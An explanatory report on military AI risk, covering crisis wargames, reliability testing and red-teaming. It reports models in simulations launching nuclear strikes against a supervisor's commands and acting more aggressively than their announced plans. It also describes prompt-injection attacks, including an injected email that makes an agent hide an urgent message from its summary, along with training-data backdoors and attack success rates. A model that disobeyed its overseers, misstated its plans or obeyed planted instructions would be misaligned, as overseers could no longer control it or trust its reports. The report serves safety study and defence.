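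Disobeying an order is a separate failure from breaking the law of war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the clearest report of it, describing simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. It also reports that models with better reasoning were no safer. This is a brief second-hand summary, so it deserves less weight than the studies with published counts. If it is accurate, it matters a great deal to any force that plans to replace human approval with written instructions to the model.

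In Payne's games, once Claude's moves went beyond low-level pressure, most were more aggressive than it had announced. This bluffing doesn't count as an error, because the rules allowed it and the announcements were meant for the enemy. The finding would matter if a commander supervised such a system by reading its stated plans.

### How far can anyone trust the games?

Decisions in these games have no real consequences, so they may not show how models would act in a real crisis. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, suggested in an interview quoted by Common Dreams that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. That could explain the results, but they would still be relevant, because a model advising in a real crisis might not understand the stakes either. Models may also behave more carefully when a crisis looks real, and none of these designs can rule that out. Jensen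 and colleagues used real countries instead of invented ones, but their scenarios were still hypothetical.

Some military software may use such simulations directly. According to Drinkall, the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, whose contractors include Scale AI, aims to draft plans and test them in automated wargames. Even a bias that appears only in simulations could then affect which plan a commander sees.

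Researchers have made more progress on the criticism that prompts and lists of actions encourage escalation. Drinkall accepts that his models may have been more aggressive because half the actions he offered them were strikes. Payne's models never used any of the eight kinds of concession available to them. But the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually meant losing ground. The rules can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 stayed restrained under the same rules when it had no deadline.

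Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of the fixed list of options by rerunning some prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the nuclear topics, they proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which included a nuclear element. Most were close to an option already on the list, often with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed list therefore distorts the answers somewhat, but probably doesn't create the pattern. Jensen and colleagues didn't test what happens over many turns, where Payne and Drinkall found their worst results.

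Companies soon replace the models that researchers test. Drinkall's figures for GPT-4o shouldn't guide anyone buying a system now, and Payne expected newer versions to overtake his three models shortly. A buyer can repeat the newer studies' tests on a new model, because Payne published his code and Jensen and colleagues released their scenarios, prompts and answers. Inconsistency has already persisted from one generation of models to the next. Rivera's group found unpredictable behaviour in 2024, and the 2026 benchmark found it again in different systems.

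The hardest objection to answer is that human players escalate too. League and Dawson note that wargames give people a strong bias towards action that does not match reality. Drinkall cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract computer games make players more likely to use nuclear weapons because the games hide the harm to people. A model that escalates in a game may therefore be doing what a human player would do.

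Of these studies, only Lamparth's compared models with people, and it left out nuclear weapons. Without such a comparison, the simulations can show that a model makes dangerous choices, but not whether it makes more of them than the officer it would replace. Jensen and colleagues propose giving experts the same scenarios. If the experts answered each scenario several times, the results would also show how often people contradict themselves.

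## How do engineers judge a system's reliability before it is fielded?

The crisis simulations tested language models alone, but a force that fields one has to judge the whole chain around it. Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues distinguish both from the decision to field the system, which is usually made by someone outside the test organisation who also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

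Testing before deployment becomes more important as human checks are removed. At the highest level in Annett and Giordano's scheme of autonomy levels, nobody exercises judgment at the moment of action. Control then has to come from institutions, doctrinal limits and validation before deployment, and testers have to find the errors that a reviewer might have caught.

### Where may the system act, and what could go wrong?

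Engineers begin by stating the operating envelope, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions in which the system may act. For the lorry classifier, this might be daylight video of open desert, filmed from below 3,000 metres. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify weather, road types and speeds. Richard and colleagues think the method could transfer to command, but a battlefield is harder to describe in advance because an enemy keeps changing it.

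An assumption left out of a system's operating envelope can be fatal. Patriot's specialists didn't expect crews to run the computer continuously for as long as the battery at Dhahran did. If the envelope had included a limit in hours, the crew would have known that they were running the system outside the conditions in which it worked.

Next, engineers look for hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. To build a fault tree, they start from the harm and work backwards through its causes. Suppose a strike on an ordinary lorry requires the classifier to flag it wrongly (1%), an analyst to accept the flag (20%) and a drone operator to miss the mistake (50%). If these errors are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities and get 0.1% per lorry. Where any one of several causes would be enough, the total is roughly the sum of their probabilities. Engineers often have no defensible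 figure for the software, so cautious ones enter a failure probability of 1. That raises the result here to 10%, which shows how much the chain depends on the two people.

Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, to look for harm that can occur even when every part works as designed. They draw a diagram of who controls what and which feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time, continues it too long, or stops it too soon.

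At Minab, the unsafe command was the approval of a target whose use had changed. A diagram of the feedback could have shown that an analyst's remark in one tool had no route to the target database. A fault tree could have included the same problem, but only if its builders had already thought of an outdated record as a failure. (It is also much easier to pick out the one missing link after an accident than to find it among hundreds beforehand.)

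The Pentagon's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, calls for this kind of work. Its foreword lists functional hazard analysis and systems-of-systems hazard analysis among the tasks new to that edition. The second is particularly relevant to command chains, where different organisations often build and approve the parts.

### More scrutiny when nobody can intervene

Under the standard, engineers combine the severity of the possible harm with the degree of control the software has to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work they must do. The table shows the result for software that could contribute to a death. The standard doesn't require an estimate of how often software will fail. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, software's reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware".

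| Software control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or tells an operator to act immediately | 1 | The same |
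| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information for a decision, but the operator need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety-related information | 5 | No safety-specific work |

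If the lorry classifier only advises an analyst, it could fall in category 4. If a drone attacks whatever the classifier flags and nobody can stop it, the same classifier belongs in category 1, and engineers have to examine its design and code as well. The standard only outlines these tasks, so the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on carrying them out.

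This scheme has two weaknesses for AI targeting. A programme can choose a lower category by relying on an operator who has only 20 seconds per case. Code analysis is also less informative for a neural network than for ordinary software. Most of the network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, so an engineer can read every line of code without knowing which objects the network will classify as launchers.

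US targeting doctrine may soon make the higher categories more common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision approved in April that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If software begins to initiate actions, a category 4 classifier could move to category 2 or 1, and its existing safety work would no longer be enough.

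### What can a clean test prove?

Engineers turn hazards into testable requirements. They might require the classifier to flag no more than one in 1,000 ordinary lorries. In the earlier example with 100,000 objects, this rate would still produce 99 false flags alongside 950 correct ones, so about 9% of the flags would be false.

Suppose testers show the classifier n ordinary lorries and it makes no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a lucky run is possible. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

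(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials to claim a failure rate under one in 1,000, and about three million to claim one under one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would then need roughly 4,700 trials to claim a rate under one in 1,000.

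The software may run these trials quickly, but someone has to determine the right answer to each. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours for 3,000 trials. Three million trials would take 500,000 hours, or almost 280 years of work for one person.

A test on 3,000 pictures often provides much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would. If the pictures come from 30 sites, and the software tends to be right or wrong about a whole site, the test is closer to 30 independent trials. Even if the software makes no errors, testers can then claim only that its error rate is under about 10%. The trials also have to resemble the cases the software will meet.

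Misses are harder to test than false flags. To show that the classifier misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent examples of real launchers, which the enemy is trying to hide. Testers can use models, decoys or simulated images instead, but they have to show that the software treats these like real launchers.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft and nuclear engineers need much lower failure rates, which quickly become impractical to verify by testing, as NASA engineers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would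 wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

As a shortcut, engineers can fix each fault they find, measure how the failure rate falls and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

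Faster testing helps only in some cases. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test can't run far ahead of real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would be enough for the one-in-a-billion target if a program received one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. Targeting software is somewhere in between. Engineers can replay a month of drone video in much less than a month, but they can't find out any faster what was really there.

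The argument also applies to targeting tools, even though most don't need aviation's failure rates, because they can handle so many cases. At Maven's claimed 1,000 recommendations an hour, an error rate of one in a million would produce one error every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. That is on the border between low and moderate reliability by Butler and Finelli's definitions, and supporting even that rate would take three million error-free trials.

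Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest. A modest claim can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and a programme that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This argument seems right for targeting software, since a force could measure an error rate of 10% or 1% with a few thousand well-checked cases.

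### Can redundancy, proof or experience fill the gap?

One response is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two will fail together in about three of every trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

The calculation holds only if programs fail independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. They failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli add that even a long test without failures can't confirm independence. If joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, a tester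 could watch for 100 years and probably see none.

Language models trained on similar texts may also make the same errors. Redundancy can still reduce errors, but a force has to measure how often its versions fail together instead of multiplying their individual failure rates.

Formal proof lets engineers judge a program without counting its failures. They write a mathematical specification and prove that the program always meets it. This works well for a rule such as "send no firing command without the commander's code". Nobody has a mathematical definition of what a launcher looks like under a camouflage net, so engineers can't prove that a classifier will always recognise one. A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

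A more promising design combines the two ideas. A complicated program does the main work, and a second program handles only the critical checks and is simple enough that engineers can hope to make it free of faults. Suppose tests show that the main program fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, and engineers judge that there is at most a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple program contains a fault. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is at most about one in a million. However, the figure for the simple program is an expert judgment, and that program protects only against errors it can detect. It could enforce a boundary on a map, but it couldn't detect that a building inside it had become a school.

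Operating history is the third possible source of confidence. Long use without failures counts as a long test under the same 3/n rule, provided the software and its use stay the same and someone records the failures. In the Iran war, US forces struck about 340 targets a day, or about 10,000 in 30 days. If investigators had checked all 10,000 identifications and found no errors, the history would support a claim that the error rate was no more than about one in 3,300. A force that replaced its model every month would have to restart the count each time, unless it could show that the old record applied to the new model.

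### Testing the assembled chain

Engineers normally test the parts first and then the connections between them. They don't repeat every earlier test once the parts are connected, because they expect each part to behave much as it did alone. When they test a command chain, they also have to include the operators. A test might give a targeting cell real software, realistic time limits and some cases with known errors, then measure what the cell as a whole gets wrong. Test reports that give only the software's accuracy omit the cell's overall performance.

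The results go into an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. For the lorry classifier, the claim could be that it flags fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary lorries within its envelope, and the evidence would be 3,000 error-free trials on a test range. The argument then has to explain why lorries on the range are enough like lorries in the war zone, because the trials alone support only a claim about the range.

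Richard and colleagues (August 2026) studied whether such arguments still work for agents. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from US, UK and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the practice descriptions, they derived eight assumptions that testers make about a system, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

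| What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, and a few samples can represent each | An agent combines its tools into new actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs | An agent chooses which sources to query |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Tools, units and other agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so early differences grow |
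| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | An agent may reorder its goals as the situation changes |
| Tested parts predict the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified in advance |
| An operator can supervise the system | An operator has more to watch, less time and a poorer idea of what comes next |

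Some of these problems already exist with ordinary machine learning, whose performance can change when real-world conditions change. With agents, testers must also evaluate a whole sequence of searches, tool calls and messages. An agent can reach the right answer after taking an unauthorised step, and a tester who grades only the answer will miss that step.

### Three command scenarios

In one of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an agent recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, one hour before that force attacks. A standard test method could put both recommendations in the class "reassign a unit" and test only one of them. If the tester picked the maintenance unit, the test would pass, even though the other recommendation could leave the main force exposed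 when it is most vulnerable.

Another agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. The picture includes the agent's earlier conclusions, stored alongside real observations, and an officer who inherits it when coming on duty can't tell the two apart. No rule triggers a new test because the software version hasn't changed since approval, even though the agent's memory now affects what it reports.

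In a planning scenario, separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces, so they can't all be carried out. Testing each agent individually wouldn't reveal the conflict. The staff officers who used to coordinate the plans might have noticed it when they talked to each other, but an agent now does that job.

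Engineers can test the whole system, but the results can be hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, which found that for seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who ran each of two designs only once could easily choose the worse one.

### Claims that testers could still support

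Richard and colleagues argue that testers should give up broad claims about agents, such as "the planning system is reliable", and defend narrower ones. They set out ten: three about what the system may do, three about its stability and four about how its agents behave as a group.

A tester could, for instance, claim that an agent is fit to recommend supply routes in one region but not to choose targets. The tester could also claim to recognise unsafe plans from the agent's recorded steps, even when the final answer looks acceptable. For the most dangerous actions, a separate program can check each proposed step against a written rule before the agent carries it out.

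Testers can also measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and recording every step. An agent that fails on one run in 20 will pass a single test 95% of the time, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. After 60 runs without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the agent's failure rate for that task.

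Testers can plant a known error in one agent's message and follow it through the rest of the group. If the third agent repeats it as established fact, the designers know where to add a check. Testers can use a language model to judge the thousands of resulting records, but no model did well on every type of task in the first expert-labelled benchmark for such judges. The models' verdicts can also change when someone rewords the instructions without changing the meaning. Richard and colleagues therefore want these models to help sort cases, not to certify a system.

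The paper includes no experiments. It infers the problems from how agents work and from the test methods' own descriptions. It shows that stored memory could make old evidence invalid, but not whether this typically raises an error rate from 1% to 1.1% or to 10%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a commander. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints and have never been tried in a command setting.

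Richard and colleagues also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They chose the experts through personal contacts. They identified supervisability as an assumption but did not assess whether testers could restore it, which would require experiments with people and a known baseline for the system's behaviour. They call this the largest gap. The announcement of Agent Network promises both testing and human oversight, but the promise of oversight therefore has less support.

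### Who approves the system?

The Pentagon judges the reliability of US autonomous weapons mainly under Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the system's behaviour later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

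The retesting rule would address part of Richard and colleagues' concern about memory, if someone notices that the system's behaviour has changed. But the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive the directive's reviews.

The directive may change soon, or may have changed already. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, says that a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

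The Pentagon has published separate guidance on testing AI components, integrated AI systems and their operational use. According to its 2024 guidance on integration, an assembled system can behave in ways that no single component explains. Such guidance helps testers who want to be careful, but it can't by itself stop an official from fielding a system early.

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it is the office best placed to object when they don't. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46 and give up its contractor support, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The law still requires operational testing of major programmes, and the individual services do most of it themselves. The effect on oversight of AI projects is hard to measure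 from outside, but the cut leaves fewer people to examine test plans as the number of those projects grows.

The incentives of the remaining organisations also matter. According to an October 2026 article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the office in charge of Project Agincourt can influence both testing priorities and funding for autonomous systems, and is to develop a new way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Quick tests can be good, particularly if engineers run them often, but an office whose main task is to field more autonomous systems has a reason to prefer tests they will pass.

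Britain's broader equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it would apply to a British targeting tool that only gives advice. It requires teams to consider safety, legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and requires major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a British programme has to choose its own.

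### When does a test result expire?

An approval rests on evidence from one point in time, but the system and its surroundings can change afterwards. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon issued new rules for weapons that defend against drones (announcement reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier test data where it is relevant. The services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

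The rule makes sense for a gun or a radio jammer, because a second review of an unchanged machine would mostly repeat the first, but it would work badly for an agent whose memory changes daily while its version number stays the same. The new rules also require officials to explain every refusal in writing and send the explanation to a central task force, but the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals. An official who is unsure about a system therefore has less paperwork if they approve it.

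Richard and colleagues suggest giving evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Engineers could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it a sample of the fielded system's inputs and compare their answers. A growing difference would show that the fielded system had changed, but not which of the two was right, since the fielded system may have learned something useful.

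Auditors have to check real cases to find out whether software's error rate has changed since it was approved. Suppose the rate was 1% at approval and has since doubled. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need to check about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 50 cases a day, that takes 16 days. A force using the software at the pace of the Iran war would strike about 5,400 targets in that time, and the higher error rate would add about 54 wrongful strikes if no later check stopped them.

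## How do security analysts test a system against an enemy who wants it to err?

The 3/n rule and similar calculations for ordinary errors assume that cases arrive more or less at random. An enemy instead searches for an input that makes the software fail, then uses it repeatedly.

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of launchers in tests. If an enemy has 50 launchers and knows nothing about the software, the classifier will most likely miss one or none. But if the misses come from particular arrangements of camouflage netting, an enemy with a copy of the software can test arrangements until one works. If each new arrangement has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, the enemy has a 95% chance of finding one that works within 300 tries. The enemy can then cover all 50 launchers the same way, and the classifier will miss every one, although it still misses only 1% of ordinary cases.

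If the system fails once in 1,000 tries, the enemy would need about 3,000 random tries, or fewer if they can learn from near misses, but they have to see the results. Without a copy of the software, they may learn that a disguise has failed only when someone bombs the launcher, and they would then lose far too many launchers in 300 tries. So analysts also need to know how much an enemy can find out about the system.

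Testing a model under normal conditions gives a rough minimum, but no maximum, for its failure rate against an adversary, because an enemy can always exploit failures that already happen in ordinary use. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that such testing provides no evidence of how the model behaves once an adversary is present.

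### From a map to a retest

Analysts begin with threat modelling, working out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. For the chain that judges the lorry, an analyst would list the assets to protect, such as the target list, the no-strike list and the authority to fire. They would then trace the data sources and mark the trust boundaries, the points where information or software enters from people or machines that the force controls less well. Social media posts and contractors' software updates both cross such boundaries.

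Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian manages SABER, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points where an enemy could interfere. They range from the surroundings in which a force gathers training data, through sensors, feeds and databases, to the model and the input it receives in use. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that security work had been "overly focused on the model".

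The map can go out of date quickly. Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026) describes an Army effort to make different companies' sensors, weapons and command software exchange data. The Army began fielding some of the new connections within 30 days of the effort's first event. At the final event, in August, 70 companies used more than 150 pieces of technology. If any two of 150 pieces could exchange data, analysts would have 11,175 possible links to examine.

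Next, the analyst lists what each possible attacker could alter. An enemy soldier can change how a lorry looks but not its database entry, whereas an intruder in the network could change the entry. The analyst then ranks the possible attacks, mainly by the harm each would cause. Safety engineers can multiply the harm from an accident by its probability, but the probability of an attack depends on the attacker, who will switch to whichever route works.

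A red team then plays the enemy. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to give the agency's red team different amounts of information about the system, to measure how much difference that access makes. Engineers fix what the red team finds, and the team repeats the old attacks and tries new ones aimed at the fix.

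The Pentagon already tests ordinary computer security in stages like these, but according to Bastian's slides it had no equivalent for AI in March 2025. One difficulty is finding people with the right skills. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led exercises against AI companies, notes that most cyber red teams lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates. It therefore recommends separate exercises for each group. DARPA chose to combine the two groups with specialists in physical deception and electronic warfare. A combined team is probably harder to organise, but it can find attacks that need several of these skills.

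### What a person might notice

The oldest kind of attack deceives the sensors with decoys, camouflage or false radio signals. Someone watching the drone video might notice that a supposed launcher has left no tracks and that nobody goes near it. But if a false navigation signal shifted the coordinates, the video would still look right, and the person would do no better than the software. Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, and SABER's red team has to consider effects on all of them.

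An attacker can also corrupt the examples a model learns from or the records it consults. A person who knows a building might spot a false record about it, as they might have with the outdated one at Minab. Almost no one would notice a few bad examples among the millions of labelled images used to train Maven's classifiers. Those examples could create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Such a model can pass every ordinary test because the tests don't include the trigger.

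People have their clearest advantage over a classifier when someone alters the object or image it is classifying. An odd pattern on a lorry's roof may confuse the software, but a person still sees a lorry. The advantage disappears if the software fails to list the lorry and nobody looks at the picture, or if the alteration is too small to see. DARPA's *SABER* programme page dates the first demonstrations of such attacks to 2014, but adds that researchers usually test them under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

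Language models have a newer weakness, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, so a sentence in an email can work like an order. A human analyst who found instructions to an AI in an intercepted report would be suspicious and wouldn't obey them. But the analyst may never see text hidden in a file, and if the attacker plants a false fact instead of an order, the analyst may believe it too.

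*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in technical documents, suggests that overriding a model's instructions is also harder than making it falsify information. With GPT-4o, the first kind of attack succeeded 30% of the time and the second succeeded every time. Across all the attacks, success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small open model.

A compromised supplier can insert a flaw before the force receives the software. Operators may notice that a tool behaves differently after an update, but they rarely know enough to inspect it. The Cipher Brief recounts a 2025 ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who implemented changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. The article reports no sabotage, but the escorts often did not understand the changes and would have had little chance of recognising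 any.

Finally, an enemy can leave the software intact and exploit how it reacts. The advocacy group ARI lists such "behavioral manipulation" among the ways to turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. If a battery fires at everything with a certain flight path, cheap drones on that path can use up its missiles. A person might ask why the enemy is behaving so strangely, as Petrov did when he saw only five missiles. But people are predictable too, particularly when they have drilled one response, and each shot can look correct while the pattern as a whole serves the enemy. (Against another automated force, a provoked reaction could also start the flash war that Altmann and Sauer describe.)

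### How often do attacks succeed?

Most published tests from 2025 and 2026 measure prompt injection against agents doing simulated office or programming work. They are still relevant to command because several targeted versions of Claude. Military and industry sources in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) said Maven's interface relied on Claude during a large exercise in Morocco. No public test appears to have attacked Maven itself.

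CAISI showed in January 2025 how much a test result depends on the attacker's effort. The strongest known attack on agents running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British government red-teamers then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the teams had not used for practice. The model had been just as vulnerable during the earlier tests, which used weaker attacks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

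A much larger competition paid members of the public to attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

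To win, participants usually also had to hide the attack from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, but a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal to the user. The agent's log records what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An officer reading an agent's morning summary could miss an urgent message in the same way.

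The participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted the agent to take. A real enemy might lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for this kind of one-turn attack. But an enemy doesn't need access to the force's own model to practise. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

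Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least on a single attempt. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for two later models come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column is calculated by assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The first two rows come from a different test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

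| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, though less than they would if each attempt were independent, probably because some tasks are very hard to hijack and others are easy. An enemy who can tell them apart will concentrate on the easy ones. The choice of model also makes a large difference. On the test that produced the last two rows, the best model from another company failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic published these results about its own product, although Gray Swan, a security company, designed the benchmark.

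Results also vary with the setting and with the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker hijacked Opus 4.8 in a programming environment in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even in random trials, 129 clean results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, and they are weaker evidence about an attacker who tries something new.

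By November 2026, attacks carried over from the public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published that month by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, describes an attacker built from teams of AI agents that shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts. The researchers tested it on 100 simulated tasks, with harmless actions as the attacker's goals so that a model couldn't refuse merely because an action looked dangerous. The attacker reliably hijacked models that had previously seemed robust, and all the target models resisted less as the attacking AI became more capable. The researchers had switched off safeguards outside the Gemini models, so complete products may do better.

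An enemy can also gain from an attack that doesn't take control of the agent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, attackers took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of assigned work it completed properly fell from 75% to about 53%. A commander whose agent fails to finish a supply plan has a problem even if the agent never obeyed the enemy. A low takeover rate can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% on the same benchmark only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

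### What should a red team measure?

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, but its meaning depends on what they count. The competition's rates are per attempt and include every failed experiment. An enemy who needs only one success cares more about the chance of getting it before time or money runs out. An average can also hide the most dangerous attacks. In CAISI's tests, five kinds of hijacking, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, succeeded 57% of the time on average.

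A second measure is the attacker's cost. The competition had a $40,000 prize pool and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prize money per attack. This figure excludes the participants' unpaid time, and a real enemy would also have to get the text in front of a military agent. Still, a force that spends millions on a system should worry if one expert can defeat it in an afternoon.

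SABER combines damage, time and cost in one score for its red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose a driverless vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. Bastian wants the red team's score to rise 20% above its starting value by the third experiment of each exercise, and ideally 40% by the fourth.

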